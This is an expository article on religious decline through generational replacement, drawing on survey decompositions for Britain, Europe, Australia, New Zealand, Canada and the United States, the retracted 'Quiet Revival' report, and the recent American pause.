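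Young and old respondents had different values of *k* but nearly the same slope, and so did respondents in different countries. Americans attended more than Britons by 1.64 points among those whose parents had never attended, and by 1.62 points among those whose parents had attended weekly. Children of devout parents were still much more religious than other children, but both groups attended less than earlier cohorts from similar homes. Retention can therefore fall without any decline in parents' influence. Recalled attendance is an imperfect measure, and the slope reflects the genes parents pass on and the schools and neighbourhoods they choose, as well as teaching at home.

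The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, in their 1981 book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, distinguished ways people acquire culture. *Vertical and horizontal transmission* defines vertical transmission as learning from parents, oblique transmission as learning from other members of the older generation, such as teachers, and horizontal transmission as learning from one's own generation. "Absorbing the surrounding culture" then means oblique and horizontal transmission. Among children with similar parents, the chance of being religious depends on how religious the other adults and peers around them are.

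The comparison between countries supports some influence of this kind, but can't show whether it comes from adults or from peers. To separate them, a researcher would need places where the two differ. For example, an influx of devout retired people makes a neighbourhood's adults more religious without changing who is in the classroom. If a school takes in many pupils from devout families elsewhere, local children get more religious classmates while the adults around them stay the same. The researcher would have to measure each child's religion beforehand and compare whole classes rather than groups of friends, because teenagers who have lost interest in church may choose friends who feel the same. Storm and Voas warn that local and peer effects are very difficult to measure with ordinary surveys.

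Immigrant families can help test the influence of the surrounding culture because parents and children grew up in different cultures, but the two generations are also at different stages of life. *Researching religion and migration 20 years after '9/11'* reports that the children of Muslim immigrants are generally less religious than their parents. It gives the difference in life stage as one reason to doubt that this signals large-scale secularization. Some young Muslims said they were "not ready yet" for the religious life that their parents expected.

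Parents may also absorb the surrounding culture and stop trying to pass on a religion. A poll of 1,013 British parents for Mark's *Passing on Faith* found that only 31 percent wanted their children to share their beliefs about God. The figure was 69 percent among Christians who attended church at least monthly, though that group was small. If parents don't mind whether their children share their beliefs, the children may drop the family religion without rejecting anything their parents taught.

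### The impressionable years

The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people are most open to influence in adolescence and early adulthood, and much less so afterwards. If it is right, the culture that surrounds a cohort in those years has a lasting effect on its members, and cohort replacement can spread that effect through the population decades later.

The ages at which people leave religion fit the hypothesis, and so does evidence that early religiousness lasts. In *Tracing the Religious Life Course*, Silverstein, Hwang and Blankholm (2020) used data that followed 385 Americans, aged 16 to 26 in 1971, into later life, along with data on their parents. Those with more religious parents were more religious when young, which was linked to being more religious in midlife and then in old age. *Religious involvement over the life course* describes a similar pattern for whole generations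 in Western countries, which drift from their families' religion on entering adulthood and then stay fairly stable on average.

People may change more at 20 because more happens to them, such as leaving home and meeting new friends, and not because older adults are harder to influence. Someone who first left home at 45 might change as much. A better test would compare how the same event affects people of different ages. In Kiley and Vaisey's panels, most questions with lasting change showed no consistent age difference, which is a reason for caution about assuming that older adults are harder to influence.

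Too many people have also changed religion in middle age for a strict version of the hypothesis to hold. Pew Research Center reports that before the mid-1990s, Americans rarely changed religion after 30. But among those born in the 1960s, 91 percent were Christian at 30 and 83 percent are now. The cohort lost almost as much after 30 as before it, though over more years. Its members were young in the 1980s and early 1990s, before large numbers of Americans began to leave Christianity, so their small losses before 30 may reflect the period more than their age. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version, in which adults can change at any age but the young change faster when the culture shifts.

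Pew Research Center cites research, including Michele Margolis's *From Politics to the Pews* (2018), suggesting that Americans form firm political identities before religious ones, and that politics may shape religion more than religion shapes politics.

### Where Stone's explanation goes beyond his data

Stone argues convincingly that studies of adults miss many of the people who leave religion. His claim that virtually all of them leave before 22 is too strong, given the losses after 30 and the continued decline among young adults. His account of the causes is much weaker. He lists schools that put careers first, political sermons, pornography, social media and a general loss of parental influence, but his data measure only when children became less religious and don't test any of these causes.

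Social media can't have started the decline, though it could have accelerated it in later cohorts. Members of the 1997 panel turned 13 in the 1990s, before teenagers had social media in anything like its present form, and they were already less religious than their parents believed.

Stone also doubts that parents are raising their children in a more secular way, because few parents in the 2019 survey called religion unimportant to their child. But a survey from one year can't show whether upbringing has changed. Later in the same article, he writes that the parents of Millennials and Generation Z were far less likely than their own parents to take their children to church regularly, which is a change in upbringing.

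Stone also discounts the influence of arguments about religion, because he thinks children are too young to follow them closely. But 51 percent of people who left a religion and now have none told Alper and colleagues that no longer believing its teachings was an extremely or very important reason they left. People may reconstruct their reasons years later, and someone can stop believing without hearing a sophisticated argument. Stone's surveys, however, never asked young people why they changed.

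His advice to parents includes daily religious activities at home and shielding children from secular schooling and unsupervised internet use. He says families who do this still succeed at extremely high rates. The Institute for Family Studies' *How parents can help their kids build a faith that lasts* likewise reports that childhood practice strongly predicts adult practice. But families who pray together every day are usually more devout to begin with, and may live among devout neighbours and relatives. Their children's religion does not show what would happen if a less devout family adopted the same routine.

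## Religious decline in Britain, Europe and elsewhere

Britain is the clearest case of a country becoming less religious through cohort replacement. Voas and Chaves measured its decline with the British Social Attitudes survey, which has questioned a random sample of adults nearly every year since 1983. Between 1983 and 2013, the share of white adults who said they belonged to a religion fell from 69 to 49 percent. Under Firebaugh's method, replacement accounts for a fall of 21.3 points and change within cohorts for a rise of 1.2 points. The net fall of 20.1 points is almost the same as the actual fall, which was 20.2 points after smoothing.

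Attendance followed the same pattern at a lower level. Replacement would have reduced the share going to services at least monthly by 8.2 percentage points, and the actual fall was 7.0. About 30 percent of the generation born before the First World War were churchgoers, compared with about 7 percent of the youngest adults. Belief in God differed even more between generations. Of people born between 1905 and 1924, 58.5 percent believed, with or without doubts, compared with 17.2 percent of those born in the late 1980s. The comparison of belief is weaker evidence because the survey asked about it in only a few years between 1991 and 2008, when the older group were elderly and the younger group were barely adults.

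### Australia, New Zealand and Canada

Voas and Chaves applied the same method to census data from Australia and New Zealand and to a large Canadian survey. The changes are in percentage points, and the last column gives the replacement part divided by the sum of the two parts.

| Measure | Years | Actual change | Within cohorts | Replacement | Replacement's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, affiliation | 1971–2011 | −17.3 | −4.2 | −11.8 | 74% |
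| New Zealand, affiliation | 1986–2013 | −27.8 | −13.4 | −14.9 | 53% |
| Canada, affiliation | 1985–2012 | −13.8 | −6.3 | −8.5 | 57% |
| Canada, monthly attendance among the affiliated | 1985–2012 | −18.9 | −4.5 | −11.5 | 72% |
| Canada, religion "very important" | 2003–2012 | −5.9 | −1.3 | −4.8 | 79% |

Replacement took away 0.55 point a year in New Zealand, nearly twice as much as in Australia. Its share of the decline is still lower in New Zealand because existing cohorts there were also losing half a point a year, compared with a tenth of a point in Australia. Most of the Australian loss within cohorts seems to have come at the end of the period, in the 2011 census.

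A lower share for cohort replacement also doesn't show that middle-aged people were giving up their religion, because the analysis starts at age 20. If young people in one country typically leave at 23 instead of 17, replacement's share will be lower there even if just as many eventually leave.

Late leaving is one possible reason for the fanning lines in New Zealand and Canada. Another is that younger cohorts contain more people who claim a religion but hardly practise it. In Canada in 2012, 41 percent of religious affiliates aged 70 and over attended at least monthly, compared with 18 percent of those under 60. If saying "no religion" became more acceptable and a fifth of non-practising affiliates started to say it, affiliation would fall by 6 percentage points in a cohort where 30 percent are non-practising affiliates, and by 12 points in one where 60 percent are. The lines would then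 fan out even though non-practising affiliates of all ages responded in the same way.

The order in which Canadian cohorts changed fits this explanation. The cohort born in 1925–34 stopped attending services but still claimed a religion. Among people born around the Second World War, both attendance and affiliation fell. In cohorts born from about 1955 onwards, the further decline came from people who no longer claimed a religion.

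### Church attendance in 39 European countries

The largest European study, Molteni and Biolcati's *Religious Decline as a Population Dynamic* (2023), similarly concludes that replacement produced the religious decline in almost all of the 39 countries it covers, at different speeds and from different levels. It uses almost 2 million observations of church attendance over more than 40 years, enough to follow individual cohorts in each country and separate period change from replacement.

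There were exceptions, and a study of eight Catholic countries with the same data shows where some of them were. Stolz, Biolcati and Molteni (2021), in *Is France exceptionally irreligious?*, converted each person's answer into the chance of attending in a given week, so someone who goes monthly scores 12/52, or 23 percent. They then applied Firebaugh's method, with these results in percentage points:

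| Country | Years | Actual change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1986–2016 | −13 | +0.5 | −14.6 |
| Belgium | 1973–2016 | −40 | −15.3 | −20.8 |
| France | 1973–2015 | −20 | −0.4 | −14.1 |
| Ireland | 1973–2014 | −50 | −20.7 | −26.1 |
| Italy | 1973–2013 | −20 | +11.6 | −20.9 |
| Luxembourg | 1973–2010 | −31 | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Portugal | 1988–2015 | −12 | −2.4 | −9.9 |
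| Spain | 1981–2016 | −27 | −5.5 | −19.7 |

Cohort replacement explains more of the decline than change within cohorts does in every country, but in Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg change within cohorts still makes up more than 40 percent of the decline that the model explains. Irish attendance fell by 1.2 percentage points a year for four decades. Replacement alone could have caused this only if the attendance rate among newcomers had been about 70 percentage points lower than among the people who died.

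The Italian and French results need more caution. Italy's two parts add up to a fall of 9.3 points, less than half the actual fall, so the apparent rise within Italian cohorts may come mostly from fitting a straight line to a decline that paused. For France, the parts add up to 14.5 points out of 20. Stolz, Biolcati and Molteni attribute the French decline wholly to cohort effects, but their model misses more than a quarter of it.

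They mainly asked whether French politics had made France unusually irreligious. French state secularism, *laïcité*, became stricter from the 1980s. If that had driven adults out of church, attendance within French cohorts should have dropped, but it hardly did. People's recollections of childhood also suggest that France was already less observant than the other Catholic countries in the 1910s. The evidence on affiliation is less clear, because the younger French cohorts diverged around 2000 while older people kept their religion.

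Elsewhere, states and churches caused adults to leave. The socialist regime in East Germany forced many people out of the churches, and scandals and the church tax seem to have led Austrians of very different ages to give up their church membership. Yet the table shows no fall in attendance within Austrian cohorts, as one would expect if those who left had rarely attended.

Molteni and Biolcati go too far when they say that historical events affecting everyone did not undermine religion. An event can affect mainly children, and its effect can then appear in adult surveys decades later as cohort replacement. The European attendance data begin in the 1970s, too late to record children leaving in the 1960s. In the recollections that Stolz, Biolcati and Molteni analysed, children's attendance dropped relatively sharply in the 1960s, while their parents' attendance declined more steadily. The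 Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that economists including Robert Barro and Laurence Iannaccone, who also used recollections, found that the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, which reformed Catholic worship, substantially reduced attendance over the long run in many countries.

### The secular transition

If replacement drives the decline in so many places, countries may be going through the same process at different times. The sociologist David Voas proposed this in 2009 in *The Rise and Fall of Fuzzy Fidelity in Europe*. "Fuzzy fidelity" is his name for moderate religiosity, such as marrying in church and believing in something but rarely praying. According to Voas and Chaves, he found that European countries started to secularize at very different dates but then changed in much the same way.

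In his account, committed religion gives way to moderate religion, which then gives way to none. Suppose that the first of four successive cohorts is 60 percent religious, 35 percent moderate and 5 percent secular, the middle two are each 50 percent moderate, and the last is 5 percent religious, 35 percent moderate and 60 percent secular. The moderate share rises from 35 to 50 percent, stays there, and returns to 35. Between the middle two cohorts, moderate religion loses as many people to secularity as it gains from committed religion, so a researcher who compared only those two could wrongly conclude that it was holding steady.

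Simon Brauer tested the model on American data in 2018. Molteni (2024), in *Rising Security and Religious Decline*, cites that test among the evidence that societies pass through an intermediate stage on the way from religious to secular. *Modeling Fuzzy Fidelity* describes a simulation in which children are less likely to take on their parents' religion when the society around them is less religious. It compares the results with nine rounds of the European Social Survey and finds that a cohort effect of this kind best explains the decline. A simulation can show that weaker transmission would be enough to produce the pattern, but not that it caused the actual decline.

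Voas compared the process to the demographic transition, in which countries move from high to low birth and death rates and rarely go back. Molteni and Biolcati also found that the decline follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again at the end. Constant underlying pressure can produce such a curve. If the odds of being religious halve with each generation, starting from 95 percent, the religious share falls to 90, 83, 70, 54, 37, 23 and then 13 percent. The fall per generation grows from 5 points to 17 and then shrinks to 10. A commentator might easily mistake this pattern for a crisis followed by a recovery.

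### Three stages in 111 countries

Most tests of the model had covered Western countries with Christian majorities. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, extended it to 111 countries, using Pew surveys from 2008 to 2023. They propose that successive generations first attend services less, then consider religion less important, and finally stop identifying with a religion. They argue that attendance falls first because going to services every week takes time and effort, whereas calling oneself a Catholic takes almost none.

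Researchers compared adults under 40 with those aged 40 and over in each country on whether they attend services weekly, consider religion very important in their lives, and identify with a religion. They also combined each country's figures on these three measures into a score of how secular it is. In the most religious countries, the two age groups differ mainly in attendance. They differ on all three measures in countries in the middle, and mainly in religious identification in the most secular countries. Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world* gives Senegal and Denmark as examples. In Senegal, 78 percent of older adults attend weekly, and the share is 14 points lower among younger adults, though almost everyone of any age is Muslim and considers religion very important. In Denmark, few people of any age attend weekly, but 79 percent of older adults identify with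 a religion, and the share is 26 points lower among younger adults.

Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues treat these countries as being at different stages of the same process, with Senegal now at an early stage that Denmark has already passed through. They did not observe any of the 111 countries going through all three stages. Their evidence is mostly age gaps in religiosity, each measured once, which could also arise if people become more religious as they age.

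Their argument against ageing is that it would have to work differently in different places. It would have to make people attend more in very religious countries, become more religious in every way in moderately religious ones, and only take up an affiliation in secular ones. This sounds far-fetched, but a uniform ageing effect would produce much the same pattern, because a percentage close to 0 or 100 leaves little room for a gap. Suppose that being over 40 doubled the odds of every kind of religiosity everywhere:

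| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very religious country, attends weekly | 64 | 78 | 14 |
| Very religious country, belongs to a religion | 99 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Secular country, attends weekly | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Secular country, belongs to a religion | 53 | 69 | 16 |

The first country resembles Senegal and the second roughly resembles Denmark, although generation has no effect in this example. The case for a cohort explanation therefore has to rest on surveys repeated over decades. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues acknowledge that the case is stronger for Western countries than for others.

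The order of the three stages depends partly on the measures. Attending every week is a much stricter test than naming a religion, so weekly attendance will usually fall below half the population first. The researchers found the same sequence when they tried other cut-offs for attendance and importance, so the choice of cut-offs probably does not fully explain it. Historical evidence also supports the sequence in Europe, where attendance started to fall in the 19th century but affiliation did not fall until the 1960s.

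They then checked the model against 17 countries that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had surveyed at least five times between 1981 and 2022. The process seems to take about 250 years and the surveys cover 40, so they capture only a short stretch of the curve for each country. The researchers placed each stretch according to how religious the country was, assumed that all countries move at the same average speed, and looked for the speed that made the stretches fit together best. Attendance again declined first, then importance, then belonging. The model fit Argentina and Australia very well. Of the three measures, it fit belonging worst overall. South Africa became more religious on all three.

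This check adds evidence that many of these countries changed over time in the predicted direction, which age gaps at one date can't establish. But it used national totals without separating younger from older people, so it can't show that replacement caused the change. The figure of 250 years also depends heavily on assuming that the speed stays constant and that no war, revolution or change of regime interrupts the process.

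### Exceptions and critics

Countries with a communist past and an Orthodox or Muslim majority, such as Russia, Serbia and Tajikistan, don't fit the sequence. Age gaps there are small, and in Albania, Azerbaijan and Georgia younger people are more religious than older people. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues suggest that communist governments suppressed religion and that a nationalist revival followed their collapse. Poland, Lithuania and other formerly communist countries with Catholic or Protestant traditions had no comparable revival, and they fit the model fairly well.

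The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data. They first adjusted for all post-communist countries, then for only the eastern ones because that fitted better. Church attendance also offers little evidence of a revival. The economists whose work the Harvard Gazette describes had expected attendance to recover after 1989 and found no sign that it did. Molteni's *Religious Change among Cohorts in Eastern Europe* (2017) reports some evidence of rising attendance, but only in Romania, Russia and Bulgaria. If there was a wider revival, it probably had more to do with national identity than with worship.

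Israel is a different kind of exception. Younger Israelis are about as religious as older ones overall. Many of the country's older Jews were secular migrants, including people from the former Soviet Union, while a large share of its younger Jews have Orthodox or ultra-Orthodox parents, who have more children. Cohort replacement still occurs there, but differences in family size offset any weakening in how parents pass on religion. Because religious countries have higher birth rates, the world's population could also become more religious for some time, even if every country were becoming less so.

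Critics of the general model argue that there is no single path to secularity and that each society's religious history depends on its own politics, culture and geography. The exceptions give them some support, because Israel, South Africa and much of eastern Europe need separate explanations, and countries with Muslim majorities have so far shown only the first two stages. Pew says it isn't yet clear whether those countries will continue or stay as they are for a long time. A useful test would be whether religion becomes less important to people in Senegal over the next few decades as those now under 40 grow older. If their attendance rises to their parents' level instead, the age gap was an ageing effect.

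Critics and supporters also disagree about why generations differ. In Molteni's view, researchers have established that religion declined in Europe and the United States through generational replacement, but not why. According to one leading theory, people need religion less as life becomes safer. Poorer and more dangerous countries are more religious, but that comparison alone doesn't show that rising security makes a country less religious, because richer countries also have more schooling, larger welfare states and looser communities.

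### The "quiet revival" in Britain

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which compared two surveys by the polling company YouGov and claimed that the British decline had reversed. According to Baptists Together's *The quiet revival*, the share of adults in England and Wales attending church at least monthly had risen from 8 percent (3.7 million people) in 2018 to 12 percent (5.8 million) in 2024. Among those aged 18 to 24 it had apparently risen from 4 to 16 percent.

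Cohort replacement could not have produced the overall rise. About a tenth of adults are replaced in six years, so the newcomers would have had to be 40 percentage points more likely to attend than those who died. Young adults can't account for the rise either, because they are only about a tenth of all adults, and a 12-point rise among them adds little more than 1 point to the total. Most of the new churchgoers would have had to be older adults who had recently changed their habits. Voas told the BBC, in remarks quoted by Premier Christian News, that there would have been "literally millions of new churchgoers" whom nobody had noticed.

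The Bible Society withdrew its "Quiet Revival" report in March 2026 after YouGov admitted that the sample was faulty (The Tablet, *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report*, 2026). The Daily Declaration reports that YouGov had failed, through human error, to activate important quality controls on the 2024 survey. The survey had over 13,000 respondents, but a large sample doesn't correct for false answers, which especially distort estimates of rare behaviour. For example, if a quarter of young respondents chose between "yes" and "no" at random, a true figure of 4 percent would come out at almost 16. This example is hypothetical, and the actual share of bad answers may have been quite different.

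Surveys that select people at random show no revival. Pew Research Center found that churchgoing Christians in the British Social Attitudes survey fell from 12 percent of adults in 2018 to 9 percent in 2024, and from 8 to 6 percent of those aged 18 to 34. When NatCen, the research institute that runs the survey, repeated it in autumn 2025, 25 percent of young adults identified as Christian, compared with 52 percent of people aged 55 and over. Of the Christians under 35, 26 percent attended monthly, down from an average of 36 percent in the three years before the pandemic. Multiplying 25 percent by 26 percent puts churchgoing Christians at about 6.5 percent of young adults, almost the same as in 2024.

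Interviewers used to visit people at home for this survey, but since 2020 most respondents have answered online. The change of method may account for part of the fall since 2018, but it is much less likely to have hidden a fourfold rise among the young. Baptist News Global notes that another YouGov poll, the British Election Study, also showed churchgoing falling, from 8 percent in 2015 to 6.6 percent in 2024. The Bible Society objects that the poll was designed to study politics and includes too few Christians. That could make its churchgoing figures too low, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell.

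Some of the changes people took for a revival were probably real but had other causes. Attendance has partly recovered from its pandemic low. Young Christians are somewhat more likely to attend than older Christians, as they were well before the pandemic. This would follow if young people who don't practise have mostly stopped calling themselves Christian. Congregations may also look younger because there are fewer older worshippers. Christian Today's *Quiet revival claims laid to rest once and for all* reports NatCen's finding that weekly attendance among people aged 70 and over fell from 18 to 9 percent between 2017 and 2025.

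That last fall differs from the earlier British pattern, in which cohorts kept their average attendance for thirty years. Even if half of the over-70s in 2025 had been under 70 in 2017, replacement could explain the halving only if none of those newcomers attended weekly. Unless the change of survey method produced most of the fall, many older people must have stopped going. The most obvious possible cause is the pandemic, which closed the churches.

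The Bible Society still believes that young people are becoming more interested in Christianity, and it told Psephizo (*What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*) that it planned to repeat the YouGov survey later in 2026 with the safeguards in place. Even then, comparing the results with 2018 would remain difficult, because the kind of people who volunteer for an online panel may change over time.

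## Religious decline in the United States and the pause since 2020

In the 1950s more than 60 percent of American Protestants belonged to the "mainline" churches, chiefly the Methodists, Lutherans, Presbyterians and Episcopalians. By the 1990s about 40 percent did, and most Protestants belonged to conservative churches such as the Southern Baptists and the Pentecostals. Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001) showed in *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* that most of this shift came from births. They also showed that switching from mainline to conservative churches, which scholars and journalists had tried to explain for three decades, had hardly increased.

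Among women born at the start of the 20th century, those in conservative churches had on average over one child more than those in mainline churches, and they started having children earlier. The gap narrowed to half a child for women born around 1920 and to 0.15 of a child for those born in 1951. Such gaps change a population quickly, even if nobody switches churches. Suppose that 60 of every 100 Protestants are mainline, that mainline couples have two children and conservative couples three, and that every child stays in the parents' church. The mainline share falls from 60 percent to 50 in one generation and to 40 in the next.

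Hout and colleagues built a simulation from General Social Survey data on family size, upbringing and current church. With every source of change included, the simulated mainline share fell by 23 points between people born in 1903 and those born in 1973, compared with an actual fall of 22 points. They then ran the simulation with one source of change at a time.

| What varies in the simulation | Share of the actual decline it reproduces |
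|---|---|
| Births | 76% |
| Switching from mainline to conservative | 4% |
| Switching from conservative to mainline | 36% |
| All religious switching, including into and out of Protestantism | 43% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because each comes from a separate run, so the 76 percent is not part of a fixed total. The births-only run also predicted that the decline would level off among people born after 1960, but it did not.

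About 13 percent of people raised in mainline churches moved to conservative ones, and that figure was much the same for people born in 1910 and in 1970. Conservative Protestants with more education than their parents used to join mainline churches often, but their rate of switching fell from 27 percent among those born in 1925 to 11 percent among those born in 1973. The switching explanation was easy to believe because observers noticed the converts to conservative churches and overlooked the drop in departures.

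Differences in birth rates explain less of what has happened since. Pew Research Center found that mainline Protestants fell from 18 to 11 percent of American adults between 2007 and 2023–24, and evangelical Protestants from 26 to 23 percent. The two groups' family sizes had almost converged by then, and both were losing people to no religion.

### The decline to 2014

Most of the American decline up to 2014 came from replacement, on the measures that Voas and Chaves chose. These are their results from the General Social Survey, in percentage points:

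| Measure | Years | Actual change | Within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or somewhat strong affiliation | 1974–2014 | −5.6 | +12.3 | −18.1 |
| Strong or somewhat strong affiliation | 1988–2014 | −7.7 | +2.3 | −11.2 |
| Attends at least monthly | 1973–2014 | −9.3 | +4.9 | −14.7 |
| Attends at least monthly | 1988–2014 | −9.2 | +0.2 | −9.1 |
| Believes in God without doubt | 1988–2014 | −7.6 | −0.2 | −7.9 |

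Over the full forty years, replacement alone would have reduced strong affiliation by more than three times as much as it actually fell. The religious revival of 1978–88, which also raised attendance, explains most of the difference. Voas and Chaves suggest that the revival may have brought back people who had drifted away in the 1960s and early 1970s. Affiliation and attendance slipped within cohorts during the 1970s, but the survey began too late to show how many people had left before then. After the revival ended in 1988, replacement accounted for almost all of the fall in attendance.

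The pattern also appears among Black Americans. Of those born before 1925, 83 percent were strongly affiliated and 76 percent attended services at least monthly. Among those born since 1985, the figures were 40 and 48 percent, though some of that gap could be due to age.

Younger cohorts also remember less religious childhoods. Of Americans born before 1935, 72 percent said they had gone to services nearly every week at age 11 or 12, compared with 58 percent of those born since 1965. Their parents' attendance fell much less, from 61 to 56 percent for mothers and from 48 to 41 percent for fathers. If people remember correctly, part of the decline was among children who did not go to church with their parents, even though their parents still went every week.

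### Adults who stopped claiming a religion

The share of Americans who say they have no religion rose from 7 percent in 1987 to 20 percent in 2012. Hout and Fischer (2014), in *Explaining Why More Americans Have No Religious Preference*, found that the share rose by an average of 4.1 points within each cohort, compared with 12.8 points in the whole population. About a third of the rise therefore came from change within cohorts and two-thirds from cohort replacement, which they call generational succession.

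In 2002, they had studied the first half of the rise, a seven-point increase up to 2000. They attributed about three points to cohort succession, three to a political backlash, and one to people raised without religion becoming less likely to take one up as adults. In their account of the backlash, churches became identified with conservative positions on sex, abortion and drugs, and liberals and moderates with weak ties to a church responded by no longer claiming a religion.

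Between 1987 and 2012, the share with no religion rose by 18 points among liberals, 11 among moderates and 3 among conservatives. That fits the backlash account, but it also fits the reverse, in which people leave their church and then come to think of themselves as liberal. Hout and Fischer therefore used the General Social Survey panels of 2006–10 and 2008–12 to compare each person's answers about religion when they called themselves liberal and when they did not. Moving from moderate to liberal doubled the odds of claiming no religion. Among people born between 1966 and 1975 who grew up in a religion, seldom attended services and called themselves liberal at least once, the model's estimated chance of claiming no religion was 17 percent when they called themselves conservative, 29 percent when moderate and 44 percent when liberal.

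Comparing the same people over time rules out explanations based on fixed differences, such as upbringing. It doesn't settle which change came first, because the main model uses political and religious answers from the same interview. A second model used people's politics from two years earlier and gave a larger effect, but Hout and Fischer trust it less. Kiley and Vaisey also found in the same panels that many changed answers revert by the next interview. Politics probably affects whether people claim a religion, but how many Americans it has caused to leave for good is much less certain.

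Most of the people who left religion had been only weakly attached to it. From 1987 to 2012, the share of adults with a strong religious preference fell by only 3 points, while the share with a weaker one fell by 11. In 2012, about two-thirds of the people with no religion still believed in God or a higher power, and 22 percent prayed daily.

Hout and Fischer also tried to explain why the cohorts differ. They scored each cohort on tolerance of premarital sex, homosexuality and marijuana, on preferring that children think for themselves rather than obey, and on rejecting God and the Bible. Together the three scores accounted for nearly all of the difference between cohorts that personal characteristics did not explain. Tolerance mattered most, and unbelief had no detectable effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any other measure that rose steadily with year of birth might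 have fitted about as well.

Later surveys show more signs of adults leaving religion. Pew Research Center found that between 2007 and 2023–24 every birth cohort became less likely to identify with a religion, to pray daily and to believe in God with certainty. The unaffiliated share of all adults rose from 16 percent in 2007 to 23 percent in 2014 and 29 percent in 2023–24. The Christian share fell by 25 points among liberals and 7 among conservatives, which is again in line with a backlash. But it also fell by 16 points among moderates, the same as in the whole country, so liberals leaving Christianity can't be the whole explanation.

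### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a woman who calls herself a "not very strong" Methodist starts to answer "no religion". Hout and Fischer count her as a change. Voas and Chaves had already grouped weak affiliates with the unaffiliated, so their measure shows no change. A measure of strong affiliation will miss most of the people who gave up a religious label, because most of them had weak ties to begin with. Voas and Chaves acknowledge in passing that since 1990 people in every cohort, especially the younger ones, appear to have disaffiliated.

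Period matters too, since their data stop in 2014 and Pew's continue for another decade. To see how much of the later decline came from replacement, one needs to know how fast the adult population turns over. In round numbers close to recent official counts, 3.1 million Americans die each year and 4.3 million turn 18, in an adult population of about 265 million. The yearly change from replacement is then

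[4.3 × (newcomers' percentage − average) − 3.1 × (percentage among those who die − average)] / 265

In Pew Research Center's 2023–24 study, 46 percent of the youngest adults, 80 percent of the oldest and 62 percent of all adults were Christian. If the people who die resemble the oldest group, replacement lowers the Christian share by 0.47 percentage points a year. This is below the limit of just under 0.6 points for a population of constant size, because fewer Americans die each year than turn 18. At that rate, replacement would account for a little under 8 of the 16 points that Christianity lost in the sixteen and a half years between the first study and the last. The estimate is rough because the gap between young and old changed over that period.

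| Measure | Years | Part of the decline due to replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong affiliation (Voas and Chaves) | 1988–2014 | More than all of it |
| Monthly attendance (Voas and Chaves) | 1988–2014 | Nearly all |
| Having any religion (Hout and Fischer) | 1987–2012 | Two-thirds |
| Being Christian (Pew surveys, estimated from turnover) | 2007 to 2023–24 | About half |

The change in survey mode explains less, since it may have added only about a point to the 13-point rise in Pew's unaffiliated share. But without comparable attendance figures, Pew's studies can't show whether churchgoing within each cohort stayed flat after 2014, as Voas and Chaves found for earlier years.

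Studies still disagree about whether certainty about God's existence has fallen within cohorts. Voas and Chaves found practically no change between 1988 and 2014, whereas Pew Research Center found a fall in every cohort between 2007 and 2023–24. The two surveys word the question differently, which may explain some of the gap. Pew's change of survey mode may also matter, because people may give a more devout answer to an interviewer than to a screen, though Pew considers its question about God one of the more comparable ones across that change. Or adults may really have started to lose their certainty after 2014. The General Social Survey would be the natural check, but the pandemic forced it to change its methods too in 2021.

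### The pause

The decline seemed to stop around 2020. According to Pew Research Center, the Christian share of adults stayed between 60 and 64 percent from 2019 to 2024, and the share who pray daily stayed between 44 and 46 percent from 2021. In Pew's latest survey, conducted from January to June 2026, 40 percent of adults were Protestant, 21 percent were Catholic, 9 percent belonged to another faith and 28 percent were unaffiliated. In total, 70 percent had a religion, about the same as in 2020.

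Religious identification was also stable within cohorts. Smith reports that 84 percent of the oldest adults identified with a religion in 2020 and 83 percent in 2025. Among those born from 1995 to 2002, the figures were 57 and 55 percent. In the previous decade, identification had been declining in every cohort.

But young adults are still less religious than those who came before them. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds who identify with a religion was 74 percent in 2007, 63 percent in 2014 and 56 percent in 2023–24. The decline slowed from about 1.6 percentage points a year between the first two studies to 0.7 between the last two.

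Several journalists have reported a religious revival among the young, and especially among young men. Smith finds little to support this:

- Of adults aged 18 to 24, 26 percent are former Christians and 5 percent are converts to Christianity. Twelve percent have left Catholicism and 1 percent have joined it. Orthodox Christianity, the subject of many of the stories, has gained 1 percent of the age group and lost 1 percent.
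- Young men are now about as religious as young women, which is new. The gap closed because young women's religiosity fell faster, and young men became less religious too.
- In a government survey of how people spend their time, 11 percent of adults born from 1995 to 2003 had attended a service on the previous Sunday in 2021, and 10 percent in 2024.

The best evidence for a revival is that 30 percent of adults born from 2003 to 2006 attended religious services at least monthly in 2023–24, compared with 24 percent of those born from 1995 to 2002. But earlier groups of new adults had similar leads that disappeared as they grew older. Smith found a similar pattern in the 2025 survey, but it included only 154 people born in 2003 or later, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

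Other surveys mostly agree that affiliation has levelled off. PRRI, a research institute that runs a large yearly survey of American religion, put the unaffiliated at 28 percent in 2025, about the same as the year before. In the General Social Survey, 71 percent identified with a religion in 2022 and 73 percent in 2024, which Smith treats as no change. But Christianity Daily's *Gallup* reports that the unaffiliated share in Gallup's surveys rose to a record 24 percent in 2025, after four years at 21 or 22 percent. Gallup conducted over 13,000 interviews, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a rise of two or three points.

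Attendance is harder to judge, because a series that begins in 2020 or 2021 begins during the pandemic. In the time-use survey, 21 percent of all adults had attended a service on the previous Sunday in 2019, 14 percent in 2021 and 17 percent in 2024, a recovery of less than half the loss. People returning after the pandemic could have hidden a continuing decline. In PRRI's longer series, weekly attendance fell from 31 percent in 2013 to 26 percent in 2025. The share who seldom or never attend rose from 42 to 53 percent over the same years, though Pew's bridge survey showed how much that answer depends on the way a survey is conducted.

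### What replacement should have done since 2020

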